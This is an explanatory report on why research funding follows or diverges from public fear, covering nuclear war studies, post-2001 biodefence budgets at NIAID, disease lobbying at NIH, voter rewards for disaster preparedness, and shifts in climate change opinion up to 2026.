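The United Nations General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up an independent panel on the effects of nuclear war, including those on public health, farming and the world economy. The UN's previous such study dates from 1988, according to the UN's *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel has 21 members, and its chair said in April 2026 that it would report in 2027, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026).

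### Why fear did not bring money

In the 1980s, public fear of nuclear war and research funding rose and fell within the same decade. Around 2022, they moved in opposite directions. Concern about a nuclear attack was high just after philanthropic funding had fallen steeply, and one of the largest donors kept to its plan to leave the field.

Research funding for nuclear war can diverge from public fear because the field has few donors. When a field depends on a handful of foundations, as AI safety research also has, one board's change of strategy can affect funding more than the fears of millions of people, who have no vote on it. The small number of donors does not explain why a foundation would leave the field, or why others did not take its place.

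Doubts about results better explain why research money and public fear diverged. The MacArthur Foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* says that the foundation "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time it had set. It does not claim that the danger had passed. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance* likewise expects little new investment unless donors change their expectations about impact or have their concerns addressed. A donor who thinks this way multiplies the size of a danger by the chance that a grant will reduce it. A war in Europe increases the danger but may lower that chance, because governments at odds with each other are less likely to reach an agreement.

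The doubts may be too strong. MacArthur had earlier supported work that led to the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. When the Soviet Union collapsed, people who already knew the subject were able to use the opportunity. A foundation that expects results within a fixed period will tend to undervalue keeping such people employed. Toma similarly argues for large, multi-year commitments because small, restricted grants leave organisations little freedom to try new approaches.

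Secrecy matters more for government research. Studies supported by the US military had suggested in the 1950s that a nuclear war could seriously disturb the atmosphere, but the public heard little about them. When GAO showed the White House science office a draft of its 1986 report, the office objected that the draft included funding options for nuclear winter that it had shared in confidence. GAO replied that nobody had asked it during its inquiry to withhold the options, and it published them. Officials also have a strategic reason to keep quiet. Scouras and colleagues point out that a government that publicised nuclear winter might look too afraid of the consequences to use its own weapons, which would weaken its threat to retaliate. In *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, Reaching Critical Will accuses certain nuclear-armed states of opposing the UN study to keep such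 information from the public, but the group campaigns for disarmament and is guessing at those states' motives.

Governments may have spent more on the question than the public record shows, because some of the work may be classified. Classified work could not have caused the fall in foundation grants, though, since foundations pay mostly for open work.

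## The 2001 anthrax letters and biodefence: from a shock to a research budget

After the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, annual funding for research on biological attack rose by more than a billion dollars, whereas research on nuclear war stayed small through two periods of intense public fear.

In September and October 2001, just after the hijackings of 11 September, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that often kills people who inhale the spores. Twenty-two people fell ill. The attacks closely fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

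Officials had known about the threat for years. Police1 reports that President Clinton had asked for more money for biodefence (protection against the deliberate release of germs and toxins), but his own budget office or a sceptical Congress cut the requests. After the letters, President Bush's homeland security adviser, Tom Ridge, chose biodefence as one of four areas for large increases. Total domestic security spending was to rise from $19.15 billion to $37.7 billion in 2003. The September 11 hijackings had killed nearly 3,000 people, so nobody can say how much of the biodefence money the letters alone would have brought.

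### One very large increase

Most of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The table uses figures from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). The baseline is the 2001 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September 2001, before doctors had diagnosed the first case.

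| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefence | NIAID other research | Biodefence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $33 million | $1,744 million | 2% |
| 2001 | $42 million | $1,999 million | 2% |
| 2002 | $187 million | $2,153 million | 8% |
| 2003 | $1,162 million | $2,445 million | 32% |
| 2004 | $1,600 million | $2,542 million | 39% |
| 2005 | $1,658 million | $2,646 million | 39% |
| 2006 (estimate) | $1,664 million | $2,695 million | 38% |

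The 2003 figure leaves out $371 million for biodefence buildings, which Congress put in a separate NIH account that year. Including this money raises the 2003 total to $1,533 million and reduces the 2004 rise from 38% to about 4%. Nearly all the growth therefore came in a single budget, which the administration announced in January 2002, about three months after the letters. Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, described the increase in *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (2002) as the largest single one for any institute in NIH's history.

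Unlike spending on Y2K, the government's new biodefence spending went in substantial part to research. Civilian biodefence spending across seven federal departments and agencies rose from $414 million in 2001 to an estimated $7.6 billion in 2005, with about 22% of that going to NIAID.

NIAID's main research budget came through Congress's ordinary yearly spending bills, while the two best-known laws of the period mainly served other purposes. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 dealt with emergency preparations and tightened control over dangerous pathogens. Project BioShield, which Congress enacted in 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years, chiefly to buy vaccines and treatments. Companies had little reason to develop smallpox or anthrax drugs that nobody would need in a normal year, so the government promised to buy them. Most of that money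 counts as deployment, but the law also let NIH award some research money faster. NIH (2005) told a House committee that it had used the new powers to award twelve grants for treatments against the most dangerous agents, along with contracts for antibodies and a vaccine against botulinum toxins.

### Why NIAID could spend it

A budget that grows more than eightfold in a year can easily be wasted, but NIAID could build on existing work, which made waste less likely. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had already sorted dangerous pathogens into categories. In early 2002 NIAID built its research agenda around the most serious group, Category A: anthrax, smallpox, plague, tularemia, botulism and the viral haemorrhagic fevers. NIAID also had expert panels to judge new proposals and a small biodefence programme, with 95 research project grants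 in 2001. By 2004 it was funding 741 biodefence project grants.

The detailed plan came after the money, however. NIH leaders recommended a large increase after 11 September, according to CIDRAP News' *Bush proposes five-fold rise in NIH bioterrorism research for 2003* (2002). The administration announced its request on 26 January, and outside experts reviewed the research agenda in early February. Ridge's priorities were already public while Fauci was still finishing a plan for spending the money. NIAID already had a list of targets, a staff and several thousand researchers who knew how to apply for grants, which was enough to write a credible plan within a few months. NIAID's *FY 2003 Justification Narrative* requested 18% more staff to manage a budget 57% larger.

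Kingdon's three streams came together in early 2002, because NIAID had a workable proposal and the government was willing to pay for it. The 1986 nuclear winter programme also had a proposal with costed options, but the White House did not want to spend much on it. A ready plan seems to help only when the government is already looking for something to fund.

Russo's *Biodefense funding struggle* reports that the plan for a new Department of Homeland Security would have transferred $1.7 billion from NIAID to the department. Scientific societies lobbied against giving the department so much authority over biodefence research, and the money stayed at NIAID. If the money had moved, a security agency would have chosen the projects, and might have chosen fewer that were also useful against ordinary infections.

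### The microbiologists' complaint

In March 2005, *Science* published an open letter to NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, organised by Richard Ebright of Rutgers University and signed by more than 750 microbiologists. They argued that biodefence was drawing money and researchers away from work that mattered more for public health. They compared the number of grants in fiscal years 1996 to 2000 with the number from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned priority bioweapons agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants on model microbes used to study basic processes fell by 41%, from 490 to 289, and grants on other disease-causing microbes fell by 27%, from 627 to 457.

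NIAID replied that the biodefence money was new, and that the administration would have given it to the Defense Department or Homeland Security if NIH had not received it. NIAID also objected to the letter's count of grants. The second period was eight months shorter than the first, and the count covered grants reviewed by only four panels, while 30 panels were handling applications on bacterial physiology by 2004.

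The first objection to the counting is right but explains only part of the fall. Converting the counts to yearly rates reduces the drop in grants on model microbes from 41% to 32%, and the drop for other disease-causing microbes from 27% to 16%. The objection about panels matters more. Slides that NIH (2005) prepared for a discussion in May 2005 list awards for the same four panels and for the temporary special panels attached to them. The first four rows below add up those figures. The last two come from NIAID's reply and count all research project grants the institute was funding that year.

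| | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards through the four panels | 222 | 119 | −46% |
| Awards through the four panels and their special panels | 276 | 242 | −12% |
| – of these, from NIAID | 158 | 154 | −3% |
| – of these, from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences | 94 | 71 | −24% |
| All NIAID grants outside biodefence | 3,168 | 3,376 | +7% |
| All NIAID biodefence grants | 82 | 741 | +804% |

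NIH had moved much of the reviewing to special panels, and the letter's count left out the awards those panels reviewed. Including them removes about three quarters of the apparent fall. Most of the remaining fall was in awards from the General Medical Sciences institute, which funds basic biology and was not the institute receiving the biodefence money. NIH blamed the end of a period in which Congress had doubled its budget. Outside biodefence, NIH's budget grew by 15% in 2001 and by less than 2% in 2005, so funding became tighter for all kinds of research.

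NIAID's figures don't fully rebut the complaint, though. Its total for grants outside biodefence includes HIV, immunology and other fields, so it could have risen while basic bacteriology shrank. The 154 awards in 2004 include biodefence projects, so awards for other work on bacteria may have fallen by more than 3%. The total outside biodefence peaked at 3,478 in 2003 and was on course to fall to 3,280 in 2005, a decline NIAID attributed to the rising cost of each grant. Miller set out both sides' data in *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, an article in the magazine *The Scientist*, and concluded that it was "certainly not a clear picture".

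The microbiologists were probably wrong that biodefence took much money from their field, because most of the new money would not otherwise have gone to microbiology. They had a stronger case that it was drawing researchers away. NIAID agreed that experienced researchers were moving into biodefence, but regarded this as normal for a new field. In March 2005, 77 NIH scientists also wrote to Zerhouni to complain about a cut in funding, but they avoided blaming biodefence for it, according to The Scientist's *NIH scientists criticize agency*.

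Biodefence also overlapped with ordinary research. NIAID's list of priority pathogens had grown to more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and the SARS coronavirus. Its funding for outside research on *Salmonella* rose by 270% between 2000 and 2004, and it attributed much of that kind of growth to biodefence money. Scientists studying food poisoning could therefore benefit from concern about bioterrorism. Some of the apparent growth in biodefence was also relabelling, because NIAID had previously funded some work on anthrax and plague from its general microbiology budget.

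Displacement is easier to see outside medical research. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters such as floods, earthquakes and hurricanes fell from $1.59 per American in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Total preparedness spending doubled over the same period because of growth in a grant programme for fire departments, most of it related to terrorism. Healy and Malhotra think the shift in priorities towards terrorism explains the fall in natural disaster spending.

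### Panic and neglect

Public health experts often describe spending on epidemics as a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments pay heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it ends. NIAID's biodefence budget followed only the first half of this cycle, rising steeply after the letters but not falling back within a few years. In December 2002, Government Executive's *NIH seeks to sustain increased biological defense funding* (2002) called the White House's willingness to keep increasing the money an open question, and from 2004 the increases almost stopped. The budget grew by 4% between 2004 and 2006, slightly less than inflation. In 2006 it was still about 40 times its 2001 level, although no similar attack had followed.

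The new spending probably lasted because it had created organisations with an interest in keeping it. NIAID was funding ten regional research centres, two large high-security laboratories and at least 14 smaller ones. In April 2004 President Bush signed a biodefence directive that gave NIH a leading role, as NIH (2005) told Congress. Hundreds of researchers had biodefence grants and would have noticed a cut. Some specialists doubted that the country needed so many laboratories. The FBI later concluded that the sender of the letters was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial.

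COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans but led to much less lasting funding for pandemic preparedness than the anthrax letters did for biodefence. During the emergency, Congress spent tens of billions of dollars on vaccines, tests and treatments for the virus. In September 2021 the White House published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on preparing for future pandemics, and in March 2022 President Biden's budget requested $81.7 billion over five years. Congress provided nothing close to either sum, though in December 2022 it passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House office for pandemic policy. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million.

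"Panic and neglect" describes this second case better, although Congress was already passing over the request while the official public health emergency was still in force. The size of the request may be part of the reason. It came to about $16 billion a year, roughly eleven times the increase NIH received for biodefence in 2003, and it arrived after Congress had spent trillions on the pandemic and its economic effects. The parties had also come to disagree bitterly about COVID-19, whereas both had supported the biodefence increase. The number of deaths did not determine how much the government would spend on research before the next harm.

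### What moves money between ordinary diseases

A single shock can't show how much attention matters in general, because there is nothing to compare it with. NIH also divides money among many ordinary diseases every year, so researchers can compare diseases that have well-organised patients with those that have none.

A 2012 study by the sociologist Rachel Best followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. It combined research budgets from NIH and the Defense Department with deaths from each disease, tax records of patient organisations, and lists of advocates who had testified to Congress (Laurel Thomas, *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*, 2012). On average, each $1,000 spent on lobbying was associated with $25,000 more in research funding for that disease the following year, according to the journalist Virginia Hughes, quoted in The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013).

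Hughes adds that cause and effect can't be separated in these data, so the figure is not a rate of return. Groups may lobby hardest when a scientific advance has made new money likely anyway, and the one-year lag doesn't remove that problem. Funding was also unusually generous in this period. Best (2019), in *Budget Battles*, found that disease campaigns succeeded most when NIH's total budget was growing and that they rarely took money from one another.

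Best also found that lung cancer and liver disease lost money because people blame the patients, and that pancreatic cancer often kills too quickly for patients to campaign. AIDS activists mobilised against a weak early response, and AIDS eventually received more research money than any other disease. The number of deaths then came to matter more because organised advocates for other diseases complained that they were getting fewer "dollars per death". Politicians pressed NIH to bring its spending closer to mortality, though NIH officials preferred to judge by scientific criteria.

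The management scholars Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, studied a larger set of cases, covering 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008. Diseases with more lobbying also had more "soft earmarks", passages in congressional reports that urge NIH to study a particular disease without legally requiring it. NIH appeared to respond by inviting proposals on that disease. Grants for projects that scientists had thought up themselves, which make up more than two thirds of NIH's grants, did not change with earmarks. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* reports that the overall effect of lobbying and earmarks was between 3% and 15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases.

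Diseases that caused more illness and death attracted more lobbying. Lobbying was also more likely to be accompanied by a change in funding where the science was promising. Hegde and Sampat infer that lobbyists may partly be giving Congress useful information, in which case their influence need not distort research. The data also fit another explanation, that NIH would have funded diseases with promising science anyway.

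Organised patients therefore seem to explain a modest share of where new money goes, and Hegde and Sampat's upper figure of 15% is a reasonable ceiling for rare diseases. Disease burden also explains some of it, partly because patients campaign and partly because of pressure to judge funding by dollars per death. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate of burden's share, and Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide*, still say there is limited systematic evidence on how research money is allocated. Neither Best nor Hegde and Sampat measured public attention directly. In ordinary years most of the money follows scientists' own proposals, which change slowly. After the anthrax letters, by contrast, the president and Congress created a new budget instead of making small changes to an existing one.

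A hazard that has not yet hurt anyone has no patients to lobby for research and no deaths to cite. Researchers are the people most likely to lobby for it, and politicians can suspect them of wanting grants.

### Would voters reward research before a harm?

Politicians might still fund such research if it won votes. Healy and Malhotra tested a related question with data on natural disasters in some 3,100 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county and election they estimated an equation that, slightly simplified, is:

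president's party's vote share = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × the party's previous vote share

Damage and the two kinds of spending are measured over the three years before the election, each as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one. The county effect controls for permanent features of a place, such as lying on a flood plain, and the year effect controls for national conditions. The estimate therefore comes from changes in spending within the same county.

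Relief spending won votes, with b estimated at about 0.45. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party 0.45 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points, which works out at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimate of c, for preparedness spending, was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief. Voters rewarded only relief paid to individuals, not relief spent on collective purposes such as clearing debris.

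Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage in the following four-year election cycle. They put its total value at about $15, assuming 4% interest and 6% annual depreciation. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Their usual explanation, that voters are short-sighted, has since met a serious challenge. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% said government should give prevention priority over relief and 20% said the reverse. People rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Majorities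 of Trump voters, and of people with little trust in government, said the government should have spent more on preparing for a pandemic before COVID-19.

Both results can be true, because the survey told people what the governor had spent. In real elections, few voters hear about a strengthened levee, while journalists cover relief after every hurricane. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation and cite evidence that state legislators underestimate how much voters care about prevention. Their evidence from actual votes is thin, because it covers only eleven referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put to voters. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all referendums put to them by legislatures. The survey's hypothetical governors also had no opponent attacking the tax rise.

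Neither study looked at research. A politician can probably expect even less reward for research than for a levee, because it pays no individual and its benefit may come decades later or not at all. If Gilens and colleagues are right, voters fail to reward such spending mainly because they don't notice it, and a shock changes that for a while by making prevention news. Some of the support is temporary, too. Between 2021 and 2023, as COVID-19 receded, average support for spending more on prevention fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the fall in support for relief.

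## Climate change: how public concern has moved since 1988

Climate warnings, hot summers and political fights have built up over nearly four decades, without any event that alarmed the United States within weeks as the anthrax letters did. Pollsters have asked about climate change for most of that time, so the record is long enough to compare how near people thought the effects were, how much they worried and how high they ranked the issue.

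On 23 June 1988, in a hot and dry summer, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee he was 99% certain that the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. The problem was new to many Americans. *Twenty Years of Public Opinion about Global Warming* (Nisbet and Myers, 2007) reports that 39% had heard of the greenhouse effect in 1986, 58% in September 1988 and 74% in 1990. In Gallup's polls, 35% worried about it "a great deal" in May 1989, 30% in April 1990, the month of a huge Earth Day celebration, and 35% a year later (Gallup, 2021). By October 1997 the share had dropped to 24%, but worry about many other environmental problems had fallen too, so the cause was probably not specific to climate.

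### Worry grew and priority did not

The table compares Gallup's figures on concern and nearness with a measure of priority from Pew Research Center (2026). In several midterm election years, Pew asked people to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about.

| | Worry "a great deal" | Say the effects have begun | Expect a serious threat in their lifetime | Name the environment as the issue to discuss |
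|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | 24% | 48% | 25% | 2% |
| 2002 | 29% | 53% | 33% | 2–4% |
| 2006 | 36% | 58% | 35% | 2% |
| 2018 | 43% | 60% | 45% | 4% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 45% | 1% |

Worry and the expectation of a personal threat nearly doubled, while the last column stayed between 1% and 4%. The drop from 2018 to 2026 may not be real, because Pew surveyed registered voters by telephone in the earlier years but all adults, mostly online, in 2026. Still, there is no sign of a rise, even though "the environment" also covers pollution and wildlife.

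Many more people express concern about climate change when they don't have to choose between issues. In April 2026, 49% of registered voters told the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University that Washington should treat global warming as a high or very high priority. In Gallup's March survey, 58% put protecting the environment ahead of economic growth. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* reports that 35% of voters called global warming "very important" to their vote in autumn 2025, only three points more than in 2014. The share rose by 12 points among liberal Democrats but fell by 4 among conservative Republicans.

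Campaigners disagree about how to interpret such numbers. The 2035 Initiative at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argued in 2026 that emphasising climate change helps politicians modestly and that they should keep it on the agenda. Deiseroth (2026), in *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one*, replied that general climate messages always test well but don't bring real political benefits. Deiseroth used to run a progressive polling firm that asked hundreds of such questions. The Pew series supports her view on salience, but it can't show whether candidates gain or lose by raising the subject.

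### When worry rose and fell

Only the larger movements in Gallup's yearly readings are worth explaining, because the readings have a margin of error of about four points and can jump for no obvious reason. In 1999, the share of people who worried a great deal was 28% in March and 34% in April. The wording of the question also changed in 2009 and again after 2014.

| March survey | Worry "a great deal" | Say the effects have begun | Say the news exaggerates the problem |
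|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 26% | 51% | 38% |
| 2007 | 41% | 59% | 33% |
| 2010 | 28% | 50% | 48% |
| 2011 | 25% | 49% | 43% |
| 2016 | 37% | 59% | 34% |
| 2017 | 45% | 62% | 34% |
| 2020 | 46% | 61% | 37% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 32% |

About two thirds of the rise in worry to its 2007 peak came before Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, which people often credit for the peak. Worry had already reached 36% in March 2006, two months before the film opened. Hurricane Katrina had struck in 2005. Early in 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a major report, and at the 2008 election both presidential candidates supported limits on emissions.

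Public concern then fell back to its earlier level. A recession began at the end of 2007 and deepened after the banking crisis of September 2008. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions, which most Republicans opposed, but the Senate never voted on it. That November someone published stolen emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, which critics presented as evidence of misconduct. These events happened within about two years, so their timing alone can't show which contributed most to the fall in concern.

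In the United States, most of the next rise in concern had happened by March 2017, when worry was eight points higher than a year earlier, although the rise is often dated to the years of the school strikes, 2018–2020. President Trump, who rejected climate policy, had just taken office, and the winter had been unusually warm. Gallup finds that the share of Democrats who worry a great deal averaged 49% from 2009 to 2016 and 69% since then. Over the same periods, the average rose from 29% to 45% among independents and fell from 15% to 11% among Republicans, with a record low of 6% in 2026.

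Europeans have been more uniformly worried. In the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys, the share calling climate change a "very serious" problem rose from 74% in 2017 to 79% in 2019 and was 77% in 2023. In Britain, two thirds of people surveyed by the research group More in Common said they were concerned, according to BusinessGreen's *Survey* (2026).

Americans' worry about climate change has stayed close to its peak since 2020, apart from a reading of 39% in 2023, but they now come across the subject less often. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, reports that 39% of Americans hear about global warming in the media at least once a month, down from a high of 57% in the early 2020s. Only 17% hear people they know talk about it that often. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do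 Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes climate change as a background issue in the election year, behind prices, war in the Middle East and AI.

### Does climate change feel too far away?

A popular explanation for the low priority of climate change is psychological distance, the idea that people think it will affect others, in other places, decades from now. If this explanation is right, most people should see the problem as remote, and making it seem nearer should lead them to act.

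The survey most often cited for this view comes from *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012). Interviewers questioned 1,822 people across Britain between January and March 2010, asking separately about when and where climate change would have effects, whom it would affect and how likely it was. People who saw climate change as nearer were generally more concerned. To the British public as a whole, it seemed near in some respects and distant in others. But people who thought poor countries would suffer most, which is a form of perceived distance, were more prepared to act.

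The public heard a simpler version of the study's findings. In the University of Nottingham's press release, *Climate change message needs to be closer to home to hit home*, Spence said that people are more likely to act sustainably if climate change becomes "more real" to them. Grist reports that later writers often cited the study as showing that people find climate change remote, although more than half of those interviewed expected it to affect the area where they lived.

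Recent American polls are similarly mixed. Most respondents say the effects have begun, and YouGov (2026) found in February that nearly half expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetimes. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 68% expected at least moderate harm to future generations, 64% to the world's poor, 58% to people in the United States and 45% to themselves. So to the extent that Americans still see climate change as distant, they mostly see it as a threat to other people rather than one far in the future.

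A correlation between nearness and concern also doesn't show which causes which. Gallup's series suggests that concern, or whatever drives it, can change how near people think the hazard is. Between 2008 and 2011, the share of respondents who said the effects of warming had already begun fell from 61% to 49%. The planet did not return to an earlier, cooler state in those years, and no forecast postponed the start of warming, so many people seem to have revised their view of the timing as part of a wider change in how seriously they took the problem. In that case, perceived imminence is partly a result of political opinion and can't be much of an independent cause of it.

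Experiments can avoid this by varying how distant climate change seems and measuring how people respond. In the two experiments in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, participants with a near focus relied more on fear when deciding whether to support climate policies, while those with a distant focus relied more on how sceptical they were. Making climate change feel close might therefore increase support among frightened people but not among calm ones. Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, had already warned that the common advice to stress local and immediate effects rested on few studies with mixed results.

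van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, then reviewed the whole literature. They looked at opinion polls, at studies that correlate distance with action, and at experiments. The polls showed that most people see climate change as happening now and close by. People who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and reducing the distance did not reliably increase action. The review covered 30 experimental studies and found very little evidence that the technique works, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023).

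The experiments may understate the effect of making climate change feel nearer. Participants typically read a single text and then report what they intend to do, which is a weak treatment for a subject they have heard about for years. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues tried to reduce social and temporal distance and found that this did not consistently change how distant climate change felt to people. An experiment that fails to make climate change feel nearer cannot test the effect of nearness.

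Still, most people do not think of climate change as a remote problem, so remoteness can't be the main reason they rank it low. People who feel personally threatened do tend to be more worried, though, and fewer than half of Americans expect such a threat. Van Valkengoed suggested to Grist that repeating the claim that most people see climate change as remote could help explain why Americans underestimate how many of their neighbours support climate policies, which may in turn make politicians more cautious.

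### Weather, news, the economy and party leaders

If nearness explains little, the swings in concern must have other causes. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) is the best-known attempt to compare the possible causes, using data from January 2002 to December 2010.

Pollsters ask different questions at irregular intervals, so Brulle and colleagues could not simply join the percentages together. They used a method devised by the political scientist James Stimson, which looks only at changes within each question. If 40% express worry in one quarter and 44% give the same answer to the same question in the next, the ratio is 1.10. Averaging these ratios across many questions, with more weight on questions that move together, gives one index of concern. Brulle and colleagues built their index from 74 surveys, then tested how far it moved with extreme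 weather, the supply of scientific information, media coverage, campaigning by advocates on both sides, economic conditions, and "elite cues", the signals that politicians send through their statements and votes.

Elite cues and the economy had the largest effects on public concern. Media coverage also mattered, but it depended largely on politicians' actions and the state of the economy. Scientific information had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none. In an interview quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), Brulle said that coverage and opinion rose and fell together in a single hump that peaked in 2007 and 2008. The team concluded in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network that educating the public was unlikely to raise concern unless it was part of a broader political strategy.

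Nine years of quarterly data provide only 36 observations, which makes it hard to separate causes that rose and fell together. Politicians also listen to voters, so some of their apparent cues to the public may be responses to public opinion. Later studies used other kinds of data and treated the four main drivers differently.

The finding that party leaders shape public concern has held up best. Carmichael and Brulle extended the series to 2013 in a 2017 paper and again found that politicians' cues shaped concern, partly through the news. Egan and Mullin, in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (2023), note that Republicans and Democrats responded similarly when the issue first drew political attention, and moved apart as American politics became more polarised. In Gallup's surveys, the share blaming human activity for rising temperatures rose from 72% in 2001 to 90% in 2026 among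 Democrats, and fell from 52% to 28% among Republicans. Merkley and Stecula, in *Party Cues in the News* (2021), found that the news carried more cues from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones. They argue that Republican voters became sceptical partly in reaction against the Democrats they saw supporting action. If so, a prominent advocate can raise concern in one party while lowering it in the other.

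National averages probably overstated the recession's role in the decline in concern after 2008, because the recession coincided with the party fight over the emissions bill. Scruggs and Benegal (2012) blamed the recession and pointed to similar falls in Europe. But Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017) followed the same Americans from 2008 to 2011 and found that people whose own finances or local economy had worsened were not clearly more likely to have lost interest in climate change. Political cues explained the changes better.

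**Weather.** The 2012 result needs the most revision here, because a national average can miss the effect of a heatwave in one state. Bergquist and Warshaw (2019) measured concern state by state and found that it rose slightly as a state warmed. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) compared Californian neighbourhoods and found that a recent wildfire within five kilometres raised support for costly environmental ballot measures by 5 to 6 points, though mainly in Democratic areas. Gallup's polls show a similar pattern for warm winters. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, the three years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter, worry was at least five points higher than the year before. Cold winters have not had the opposite effect. In 2014, when 66% of Americans said the winter had been colder than usual, worry rose by one point. In 2026, 45% of people who had a colder winter blamed that on climate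 change too. Weather seems to raise worry slightly among people already inclined to link it to climate change.

**Media coverage.** Since the early 2020s, the share of Americans who hear about global warming at least monthly has fallen by 18 points, but the share who worry a great deal about it has barely changed, from 43% in 2021 to 44% in 2026. Politics may explain why worry stayed high as coverage fell. One possibility is that worry has become part of how Democrats see themselves, so it no longer depends on regular news. Another, suggested by Gallup, is that the Trump administration's reversal of climate policy has kept people worried.

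### COVID-19 and the finite pool of worry

Concern about climate change had fallen during the recession, which seemed to support the finite pool of worry hypothesis. COVID-19 was a much better test because it frightened nearly everyone at once, had no obvious connection with climate policy, and began when researchers already had surveys under way.

In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, at the end of the first lockdown. Concern about climate change had hardly diminished, and respondents rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19. Because the same people answered twice, a change in who took part can't explain the result. But the surveys were fourteen months apart, so they can't show whether concern rose during the protests of 2019 and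 fell back in the spring of 2020.

Gallup's 2020 survey ended on 13 March, the day President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19, and found that 46% of Americans worried a great deal about climate change. A year later, after more than half a million American deaths, the figure was 43%, a change within the margin of error. Unemployment had passed 14% in April 2020, higher than at any point in the 2008 recession. The lack of a clear drop in concern is therefore another reason to doubt that a bad economy by itself greatly reduces it.

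Around 2020, Europeans gave the environment and climate change less priority, but their concern about climate change barely changed. Eurobarometer surveys regularly ask people to name the two most important issues facing the European Union. Mentions of the environment and climate change fell by 8 points between autumn 2019 and summer 2020, to 20%, while mentions of the economic situation rose by 16 points. Over roughly the same period, the share of Europeans who called climate change a very serious problem fell only from 79% to 78%.

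Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*, distinguished worry from attention using data from several countries. People who became more worried about COVID-19 did not become less worried about climate change, and often worried more about both. But attention to climate change fell on measures such as the number of social media posts about it. The finite pool therefore seems to be attention, not worry. A new crisis can push a hazard off the agenda while polls still show high concern about it.

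### "Twelve years" and the school strikes

Climate change has no fixed date, so advocates have often set deadlines. In 2007 the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, said action after 2012 would come too late. The most famous deadline came from the IPCC's special report of October 2018 on warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. *The Guardian* headlined its story with the claim that the world had 12 years to limit a climate change catastrophe. In January 2019 Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people feared the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed the problem. She later said nobody should have taken this literally.

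The report forecast that, at the current rate, warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. It also described computer scenarios that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, in which carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. The twelve years came from these scenarios and were the time left to make the 2030 cut if the world wanted to meet the 1.5°C target. The report described the damage as growing with each increment of warming and did not predict a catastrophe in 2030. Myles Allen, one of its lead authors, asked protesters in 2019 to stop implying that something globally terrible would happen in 2030.

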